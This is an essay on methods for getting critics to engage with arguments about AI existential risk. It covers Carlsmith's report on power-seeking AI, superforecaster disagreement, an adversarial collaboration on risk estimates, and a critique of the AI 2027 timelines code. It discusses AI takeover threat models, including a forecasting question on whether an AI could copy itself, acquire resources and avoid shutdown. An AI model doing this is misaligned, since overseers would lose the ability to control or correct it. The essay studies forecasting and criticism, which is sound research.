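Few of the superforecasters seem to have held the moderate view suggested by their final median of 40% for premise 6. In the first round, nine of the 21 gave the premise at least 95%, and eight gave it 20% or less. Some in the low group may have thought that a world run by AI could be good, and others may have made the same mistake as the computer scientist. The median doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and it can shift a long way when only a few people change sides. Still, premise 6 doesn't explain most of the disagreement. If Carlsmith's 95% replaced the 40%, the product of the superforecasters' medians would still be only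 0.5%.

With the 40%, they multiply to 0.2%, but the forecasters' median for the overall risk was 1%. Each forecaster could still have been consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument and give the steps 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 90%. The median for each step is 90%, and those medians multiply to 81%. But the three people's overall estimates are 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9%. In the superforecasters' first round, the medians multiplied to 0.9%, which was higher than the median overall estimate of 0.3%.

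Good Judgment also asked about AGI in general. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together, these estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4%. The later end date could explain why this is higher than 1%, but the number of steps might also matter.

### Whether splitting an argument lowers the estimate

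Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith described three ways it could happen.

One is that people fail to imagine the earlier premises being true. Premise 5 assumes a world in which developers have already deployed AI that did a trillion dollars of damage. Governments in that world are probably less competent than most people expect, so anyone who keeps their usual opinion of governments will give premise 5 too low a probability.

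People may also hesitate to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 90% on any step can't give a six-step argument more than 53%, or a ten-step argument more than 35%, however good the evidence is.

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, because a catastrophe might happen in some other way. Carlsmith thought he should add a percentage point or two for this.

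He argued in defence that a short argument can hide how many conditions must hold for it to be true. He also tried a version with three premises, gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This was a weak test, as he more or less admitted, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

Soares thought Carlsmith should have broken survival into steps, rather than catastrophe, because survival needs many things to go right. If survival required six successes, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have only a 26% chance of surviving. The same reluctance to give high probabilities would then raise the estimated risk instead of lowering it.

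Lifland compared the problem to a board game, in which good players aim for positions from which they expect to win. He thought the report encouraged readers to picture one AI system taking over, when they should ask how the world could reach a state where nobody deploys such a system. The number of developers then matters much more. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Carlsmith agreed that the world would have to reach such a state. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

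The reviewers' own numbers offer some evidence. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. One superforecaster's answers multiply to 0.4%, against an overall estimate of 15%, and another's multiply to 0.007%, against 5%. These three evidently didn't believe the product of their own answers. They may have been correcting for the fallacy or counting other routes to catastrophe, and the two superforecasters may have misunderstood a conditional question.

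More than half of the superforecasters gave an overall figure close to the product of their answers about the individual premises. They probably just multiplied those answers, in which case the overall figure can't be used to check them.

In comments under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith discussed his middle premises, which together imply about a 10% chance that APS systems will disempower humanity once people can build them and have strong incentives to do so. He didn't think 10% was obviously overconfident, though he took some objections of that kind seriously.

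None of this shows how large the bias is, and a direct estimate can be biased too. An organiser can at least expose the problem by asking critics for an overall probability before they see the premises and again afterwards. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten, the critic should say which premise seems wrong.

### When a critic's number should count

Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters, even though his own estimate was by then at least ten times theirs. He explained that their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and that he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for the many thoughtful people who think the risk is lower than he does. And he considered premise 6 largely a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives nobody much authority.

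An author who has already allowed for critics' disagreement has good reason to change an estimate only slightly in response, but some change is still necessary. As Carlsmith recognised, if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower numbers have to reduce it. Suppose an author puts the risk at 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that the forecasters will come in lower, and would move to 14% if they came in higher. To be consistent, the author must move to 9% if they come in lower (0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 = 10). Authors could write down both reactions before they see the critics' numbers, which Carlsmith said he hadn't done.

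Waiting for a persuasive argument is harder to defend. Carlsmith thought much of the disagreement was about how to weigh the considerations, not about which ones exist. He acknowledged that this is hard to argue about and may be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, an author who ignores any number that comes without a convincing argument will miss forecasters' main contribution. The author also decides what counts as convincing. An author with a blind spot will tend to find arguments against it weak, and Carlsmith wrote that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were heavily selected for being concerned about it.

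However, a low number may only reflect a habit of expecting nothing dramatic to happen. A number given without reasons therefore deserves weight mainly when the critic clearly understood the question and has a good record on similar ones. The eight low answers to premise 6 raise doubts about whether the critics understood the question. The relevant record is how well forecasters have done on AI.

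### The Persuasion Tournament

The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a contest the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants spent four months completing four stages and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

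The explanations did little to bring the two sides together. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while superforecasters put it at 1%. The groups were proportionally closer on the chance that a disaster would kill at least a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period, at 20% and 9%.

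Carlsmith took the tournament as evidence that superforecasters generally reach lower estimates than his even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A participant objected in a comment on his post, saying that in their group there had been hardly any debate and most superforecasters hadn't engaged with the arguments in any depth. The participant added that the forecasts had taken much less effort than you would expect from how people wrote about them.

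This is one person's account, mostly of one group. If it is typical, the tournament shows what superforecasters believed when they arrived rather than what they would believe after a serious debate. Karger answered such complaints by saying that participants in the institute's later adversarial collaboration had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still barely converged. That is good evidence that more discussion wouldn't have closed the gap, but it doesn't make the tournament's forecasts better informed.

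### Forecasting records on AI

The tournament's participants greatly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities each group gave to four outcomes that had occurred by mid-2025.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
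| Top score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July.

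Experts made some very large errors too. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI wouldn't solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by the end of 2027 at 7%.

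Two of Carlsmith's more worried reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have been wrong in the opposite direction, though by less. They helped write AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves very quickly. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. They were grading their own work, but Todd also counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

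These records are a good reason to trust superforecasters less on how fast AI will improve, but a much weaker reason to doubt the 1% estimate of catastrophe. This is because the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report weren't especially doubtful about AI's capabilities. They gave premise 1 an 80% chance, more than he did. They disagreed with him about whether AI would do enormous damage and whether people could recover, and no resolved question has tested those predictions.

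The two subjects are partly related, because if AI improves faster than forecasters expect, people will have less time to respond to warnings, and premises 4 and 5 become more likely. But fast progress hasn't always had large effects on society, so someone can be badly wrong about benchmarks and still be a good judge of how society will react. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right.

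To test more directly whether short-term accuracy goes with a particular view of long-term risk, the Forecasting Research Institute compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither people who are worried about these risks nor those who aren't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

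This doesn't prove that short-term skill is useless for judging long-term risk. There were only 38 questions, and many were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Individual forecasters did worse on the set than a simple rule that nothing would change. People who expect little to happen do well on a test like this, but that habit makes a sudden transformation harder to notice.

Carlsmith's premises also differ from the questions on which forecasters have mostly proved themselves, because all but the first are conditional. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. People may not share that weakness, although the odd answers to premise 6 suggest that some do. Alexander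 also calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field in which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail, but notes that some experts don't think there is a problem.

The next batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 1% and experts at 9%.

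## Making sure outsiders attack the argument that was made

Some of the superforecasters who gave Carlsmith's last premise a low probability may have answered a different question from the one he asked. Such a misreading wastes the critic's work and gives the author an excuse to ignore the critic's better points. Misreadings tend to have a few common causes, and an organiser can prevent many of them before the criticism starts.

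### Old texts, technical words and summaries

Gavin Leech, a judge in the 2022 criticism contest, read 170 of its entries and reported that almost all the academic papers attacked a seriously outdated version of effective altruism, from before the movement turned towards the long-run future. Some criticised a 2009 work by the philosopher Peter Singer as if this were the same as criticising the movement. Leech made an exception for a paper by Sundaram and colleagues, who knew the movement's current thinking well and still held very different views.

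Leech left out his examples because he thought including them would be mean, so readers can't check his judgement. He was also an insider assessing outsiders. His report is still plausible, because an academic paper can take years to write and publish, while a community that argues on internet forums can change its mind in months. The exception is encouraging, because it suggests that outsiders can catch up with the community's current arguments without adopting its views.

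Criticism of an old text can still be relevant. If people joined a field because of a book from 2014 and never re-examined the step in its argument that persuaded them, a critic of that book is attacking something they still rely on. An organiser should ask the author which texts the argument depends on and which the author no longer defends.

Readers can also mistake a new argument for an older one that it resembles. Field asked AI experts what they found implausible in a short passage they had just read. One complained that forecasting AI progress by orders of magnitude reminded them of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. As the expert recalled, Kurzweil expected human-level intelligence once a chip had as many transistors as the brain has neurons. But someone can extrapolate trends in computation without believing Kurzweil's claim about transistors.

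Technical terms are easy to misunderstand when they look like ordinary words. Garfinkel and Carlsmith misunderstood each other about "planning", and "existential catastrophe" is worse because specialists define it differently. Carlsmith thought humanity's permanent loss of power to AI would almost certainly be one. The Forecasting Research Institute has used the term for extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. If AI took over but kept billions of people alive and comfortable, Carlsmith would probably call that an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet the institute's definition.

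Even an author's own summary can mislead. In the abstract of the survey, Field wrote that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and that 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more. A critic who read only the abstract would get this wrong through no fault of their own.

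Insiders misread things too, especially when they rely on memory. Leech likened one contest entry to an argument by the physicist David Deutsch, which he remembered was about how long computations take. The entry's author replied that Deutsch hadn't discussed that, and Leech agreed at once that Deutsch's argument was about what computers can compute at all.

### Etzioni and *Superintelligence*

Authors often claim that critics have misread them, and sometimes readers can check whether that is true. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5%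 in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni presented this as refuting the surveys Nick Bostrom had cited in *Superintelligence*.

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni wasn't addressing the reason for the book's impact, which was its explanation of why superintelligent AI could be dangerous.

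The book supports them. Bostrom wrote in the preface that his argument doesn't depend on a breakthrough being near, and most of the book is about what superintelligence would do whenever it came. He does use surveys of researchers to discuss when human-level AI might arrive, and Etzioni could fairly dispute those. AI Impacts notes that Russell himself chose "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, although he was one of the best-known scientists warning about the danger, so the other people who chose that answer may have been worried too.

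Dafoe and Russell were right that a question about dates can't show whether experts see a threat. But the 25% of respondents who answered "never" rejected a premise that Bostrom's argument does need, and so gave a relevant reason to doubt it.

### Whether ignorance causes doubt

If misreading were the main reason for scepticism, a good briefing would change many sceptics' minds. Field suspected as much, but people who are already worried about the risks may simply read more about them.

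The mix of people in the sample could also explain most of the −0.23 correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that people overstate the risks, even if learning the safety vocabulary persuades nobody. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, who knew the safety terms much better than the others. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. That put them about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else. Suppose they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, and that among everyone else familiarity had nothing to do with opinion. The whole sample would still show a correlation of about −0.18 (0.093 × 0.907 × 1.5 × −1.45).

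Field's survey also included a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, picked at random: a summary of the alignment problem by Russell, a warning about new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

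This is only weak evidence against Field's suggestion. Just 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, and five minutes is too short to learn a research literature. A better test would give well-informed sceptics weeks to study the case for concern and see whether they still disagreed.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a study much like this in April and May 2023. In its tournament the year before, superforecasters and experts had failed to persuade each other, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. Others thought the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

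Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which the institute released in 2024. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

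Over the eight-week study, the sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other material its staff recommended. They could also question AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two sides debated on a private forum where moderators stepped in if the discussion turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

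By the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The highest estimate among the sceptics, 2%, was still below the lowest in the concerned group, 2.4%.

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe, as the study defined it, to an AI takeover. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

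Participants in adversarial collaborations in other fields don't usually change their minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. But academic collaborators can run new experiments together, whereas participants in the AI study have to wait until 2030 for the answers to most of their questions.

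### How well they understood each other

After the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched fairly well. Both wrote, for example, that the sceptics thought killing everyone would be hard and distrusted theoretical arguments without evidence. Both also wrote that the concerned group expected rapid progress and thought alignment was a difficult technical problem.

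The summaries did leave out some important points. The sceptics had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI that could destroy humanity, and that there was little evidence it would have the goal of harming people. Neither argument was a main theme in the concerned group's summaries of the sceptics' case, yet Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that timing and AI's goals were two main sources of disagreement. The sceptics' summaries left out the concerned group's argument that survival requires many things to go right. Participants could list only three arguments per side, so they may have understood these points but thought others were stronger.

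The test also wasn't very strict. The researchers judged the match themselves and knew who had written each summary. They didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants complained that it hadn't. Still, the two sides described each other's main arguments well enough that misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap of 20 percentage points between them.

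### What did divide them

| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| The same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
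| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups agreed that powerful AI was likely this century and that it could eventually do terrible harm. They disagreed much more about how soon. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, and that society would be slow to adopt AI and quick to react to danger.

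The wording of the question also made a large difference. The concerned group's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics', but for the wider set of bad outcomes by the same date it was less than five times as high. In percentage points, though, the gap grew from 20 to 27, so the broader definition didn't remove the disagreement.

Short-term predictions explained little of the disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of participants on this question, the team calculated that learning the answer would narrow their gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points on average.

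The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something much smarter.

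Each side mostly trusted its own people. The concerned group said it would learn a lot if several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic wouldn't count that as evidence. The sceptics would learn most from other superforecasters changing their minds. An organiser therefore shouldn't expect an outsider to accept a premise because respected insiders do, even if the outsider understands it well.

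### Objections to the study

Several people criticised the recruitment in comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. One participant pointed out that the institute had picked the sceptics for being sceptical, so their failure to change their minds was much weaker evidence than if it had picked superforecasters at random. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics agreed in part, but thought their failure to change their minds after so many hours of research and debate was still some evidence.

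The sceptics weren't extreme for superforecasters. In the earlier tournament, the median superforecaster had put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, well within the 1% limit. The concerned group was less typical of experts, whose median had been 3%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of the group's members. The study had only 22 participants and shows only what happened when these two groups talked. The sceptics might have found typical experts easier or harder to persuade.

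Another commenter objected that the definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expected. He thought AI that took over would probably expand the economy and might well keep some people alive. The institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition but struggled to write one that anyone could judge clearly, and that its concerned advisers thought the narrower one covered enough. It had also asked about the deaths of 60% of humanity and still found a large gap. This only partly answers the objection, because AI could take power without killing most people.

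Neither objection gives us reason to think that misunderstanding caused the gap. If anything, the study suggests that correcting misreadings won't produce agreement. An organiser can still expect it to lead to better objections.

### Checking comprehension first

The simplest check is to have the critic summarise the argument on one page and begin criticising it only after the author accepts the summary. This takes little time and catches errors while they are still easy to fix. The author should support every correction with a passage from the text. If no passage supports a correction, the critic has read the text correctly and the author needs to revise it.

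An author may still reject a fair summary because it makes the argument look weak. The economist Bryan Caplan's "ideological Turing test" avoids this problem. The critic writes a defence of the argument as if they believed it, a real believer writes another, and the critic passes if judges reading the unsigned defences can't tell which is the critic's. A small panel can't measure this precisely. If six judges guess, at least four of them will identify the critic about a third of the time (22 chances in 64), so the organiser shouldn't fail someone on a vote of four to two.

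Passing also doesn't require the critic to join the community. Collins and Evans's work on interactional expertise suggests that outsiders can learn a field's language by talking with practitioners. For the treaty argument, an arms-control historian could spend an afternoon talking with two AI researchers who disagree about whether capability depends on the size of training runs. The historian would then be less likely to mistake one camp's view for common knowledge.

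If critics need a written briefing, the author should write it with an informed dissenter. The author might write, "Because capability depends on the size of training runs, a cap would slow progress." The dissenter could change this to, "The author assumes that capability depends on the size of training runs. Some researchers think better algorithms could make up for smaller runs." The second version explains the argument just as well and shows critics which assumption they can attack. The briefing should also define technical terms and list the older texts the author no longer stands by.

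### When an author claims a misreading

Even after these checks, some authors will answer an objection by saying that the critic has misunderstood. The organiser can then ask someone to restate the objection against the correct claim and see whether it still holds. The author shouldn't do this alone, since it is easy to restate an objection so that it fails. Preferably, the critic should write the new version and an informed dissenter should check it.

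Here is how the test might work on Etzioni's survey and two remarks by sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.

| Original objection | Possible complaint | Restated objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most experts think superintelligence is more than 25 years away | The argument doesn't assume an early date | We have decades to prepare, so there is no need to start now | Survives if preparation takes less time than we have |
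| AI would have to become sentient to cause extinction, and that may need new breakthroughs | The argument doesn't require consciousness | AI would have to act independently, and that may need new breakthroughs | Survives |
| AI is as likely to become benevolent as malevolent | The argument doesn't require malice | An AI that is indifferent to people would leave them alone | Fails unless the critic explains why it wouldn't compete with people for resources |

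The sceptic who talked about sentience added that "you might just call it independent agency". An author who stopped reading at "sentience" would have dismissed a serious objection because of one word.

Etzioni later offered a reason to think there would be time to prepare. The forum post *new article from oren etzioni* summarises an article in which he listed warning signs that would come before human-level AI, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. The post argues in reply that anyone deploying such systems would already have had to solve limited versions of the safety problem, and that whether those solutions would work for AGI is a separate question. This disagreement is much more useful than the one about the survey, because both sides are now discussing whether people would have enough warning.

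When several critics independently misread a passage in the same way, it is probably unclear. The author should rewrite it even if none of their objections is valid.

### What a briefing can pass on

The main danger of briefing outsiders is that they may absorb the premises they are supposed to test. Kestin and Soares found signs of this at their Harvard event, where newcomers became more worried and more confident in their estimates. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how much they knew about the subject, but afterwards people who knew less gave higher estimates.

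Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin put counterarguments to him for much of a 35-minute conversation. So having someone raise objections doesn't necessarily protect newcomers from a persuasive advocate. But the newcomers at this event may have learned something true, and some may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. The survey can't distinguish these explanations.

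The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration got far more one-sided material and hardly changed their views, but they had already spent months on the subject and defended their forecasts in writing. So it seems safer to brief people who have recorded a view than people who are still forming one, and to brief them in writing rather than introduce them to a charismatic author.

A calculation with the invented panel from earlier gives a sense of how much contamination an organiser can tolerate. Three unbriefed outsiders each have a 15% chance of finding a hidden flaw, so all three miss it 61% of the time. Suppose a briefing doubles each one's chance to 30%, but with probability b it also gives all three the insiders' blind spot, in which case none of them finds the flaw. The chance that they all miss it is then

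b + (1 − b) × 0.7^3

If b is 20%, the briefed panel misses the flaw 47% of the time, a clear improvement. The briefing does more harm than good only if b is above about 41%. These numbers could easily be wrong, but they suggest some risk of contamination is worth accepting when outsiders would otherwise badly misread the argument.

The organiser can reduce the risk further by having critics read the argument before the briefing, give each premise a probability and write down their first objections. Critics can revise their answers after the briefing, but the organiser keeps both versions. If a critic drops an objection, the organiser should ask what changed their mind. If the critic says "I hadn't realised that the cap would apply to every country", the briefing corrected a misreading. If the critic says "Everyone in the field seems to agree that capability will outrun control", they have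 accepted a premise without testing it, and the original objection should stay on the list.

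## How much work to ask of a critic

Once critics understand an argument, the organiser has to decide how much work to ask of them. Most reviewers spend a few hours reading the text and sending comments, though the author may have spent years on it.

AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland helped write, gives an idea of how much more work can go into writing a strategy argument than into reviewing it. In the interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that he wrote a first draft in early 2024, a third full-time author joined in the middle of that year, and they published the scenario in April 2025. That suggests about 5,000 hours of work, so a reviewer who spent five hours on the scenario did about a thousandth as much.

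Authors also know which of their numbers come from data and which are guesses, while a critic has to find out. Working out what follows from a sentence like "each doubling takes 10% less time than the last" takes much longer than writing it.

An organiser can ask for several levels of work. Here is what each might involve for the treaty argument.

| Work | What the critic does | What it can reveal |
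|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Follows the reasoning from the premises to the conclusion | Steps that don't follow, vague terms, unstated premises |
| Checking sources | Looks up the evidence that capability depends on the size of training runs | Wrong figures, missing data, sources that support a weaker claim |
| Rerunning the model | Opens the spreadsheet and changes one input at a time | Bugs, gaps between text and model, guesses that decide the answer |
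| Building a rival model | Estimates the treaty's delay separately, perhaps from past arms treaties | Assumptions hidden in the structure of the author's model |

Adding readers can't make up for a level that everybody skips. If a hundred people read the text but none of them opens the spreadsheet, they will all miss any bugs in the spreadsheet.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, month by month, how AI could become superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its several research supplements include a forecast of when the necessary AI would arrive. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

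According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, hundreds of people reviewed the text. The named reviewers include Neel Nanda, Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of current AI. Marcus said he had read only a little of the draft, although the authors had sent him the whole website, so readers can't tell from the list how much each reviewer read.

Lifland told Filan that the team finished the timelines forecast later than some of the other research. The forecast served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, because changing the dates in the story would have taken a lot of work. Many reviewers therefore probably commented on the story before there was a finished model to check.

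In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal, a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI, published a critique of the forecast. Working in spare time, titotal went through about 300 lines of code, drew about a dozen graphs and questioned the forecast's authors. The critique was almost as long as the document it criticised, and it covered only one of the supplements.

The forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods used METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR classifies each task by how long it takes a person. In early 2025 the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The forecasters extended the trend in task length until it reached the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose tasks that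 take a person ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose tasks that take six weeks.

They gave a weight of 40% to 45% to a version in which progress keeps accelerating. The first doubling of task length takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The write-up included no equation for this, so titotal worked one out. The doublings take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.645 months and so on, and the total time for n of them is

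4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The table applies this to an AI that starts with 15-minute tasks, with 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doublings | Months since the start | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 18 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29 | 256 hours, or about six working weeks |
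| 20 | 40 | 131 working years |
| 40 | 44 | 137 million working years |

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, around the start of 2029, whatever task length it starts from. An AI that begins with 15-minute tasks reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold in about 37 months. One that begins with 15-nanosecond tasks needs 36 more doublings but gets there only eight months later.

A Reddit user tried something similar by putting 15 nanoseconds into the published code, which also includes other growth curves. The most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The test changed one number, so any of the hundreds of reviewers could have run it if they'd had the code.

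The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of acceleration. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 90 months. At 15%, it would take 30 months. The original model treated its 10% figure as exact, although it allowed for uncertainty about most of its other inputs.

The authors replied that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling time, because how hard it is to double depends on how capable the AI already is. They also defended the curve's rise to infinity, which they said must happen eventually because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no longest task.

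Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies the date. The reply about the starting point means that two inputs that look separate in the code have to change together. An argument that the curve must eventually reach infinity doesn't show that it will within 45 months.

### Other errors and the authors' answers

| What titotal found | How the authors answered |
|---|---|
| If the model runs backwards, it implies that AI tools slowed researchers down in 2022 | This came from a bug, and fixing it moves the median nine months later |
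| The second method fits a curve to AI scores on a set of research tasks, but the simulation never uses the curve | The curve informed the dates that the forecasters chose by hand, and the authors clarified the text |
| A graph that the authors had shared as the scenario's prediction didn't come from the model | They apologised, but said a typical run of the model would have made recent data look more favourable to short timelines |
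| One argument for acceleration, that companies now release models sooner after training, points the other way if it points anywhere | They removed it |
| The "exponential" version also grows faster than an exponential, because AI speeds up research in it | They added a note |

Nobody could have found the bug by reading the story, because it was in the code that calculated how much AI speeds up AI research. The speed started at 1.1 times the normal rate and rose to 8.5 times when superhuman coders arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those two figures, which is about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the extra speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives about 1.9.

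Titotal also showed that METR's 11 data points were too few to choose between very different forecasts. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted the data about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted infinitely long tasks and the other predicted tasks of a few months. The authors liked this part of the critique.

Titotal also made a mistake, claiming that the authors had left an important input out of the write-up when it was in a table. Titotal corrected this and apologised.

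Lifland and Kokotajlo responded within weeks. They promised titotal $500 and said the criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. Lifland later added that the corrections might well move it significantly. In December 2025 the authors published a much longer response, rejecting most of the criticisms and denying that the model was bad.

Their own figures show that the checking mattered. They had also paid $500 to another critic, Peter Johnson. The two critics' corrections, along with a few improvements the forecasters made themselves, moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

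Lifland and his coauthors argued that an imperfect model is still better than intuition alone. They said people can't avoid guessing when powerful AI will arrive, because even the decision to go to law school depends on it. This is a good reason to build a model and publish the code, which allowed titotal to find the errors, but not for readers to put much weight on the date. Lifland hadn't put much weight on it either. One version of the model gave him a median of December 2028, but he forecast 2030, partly to allow for mistakes he didn't know about.

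### The forecast since then

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a replacement for its old model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later. With each input at its median and accelerating growth, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, while the new one predicted December 2031.

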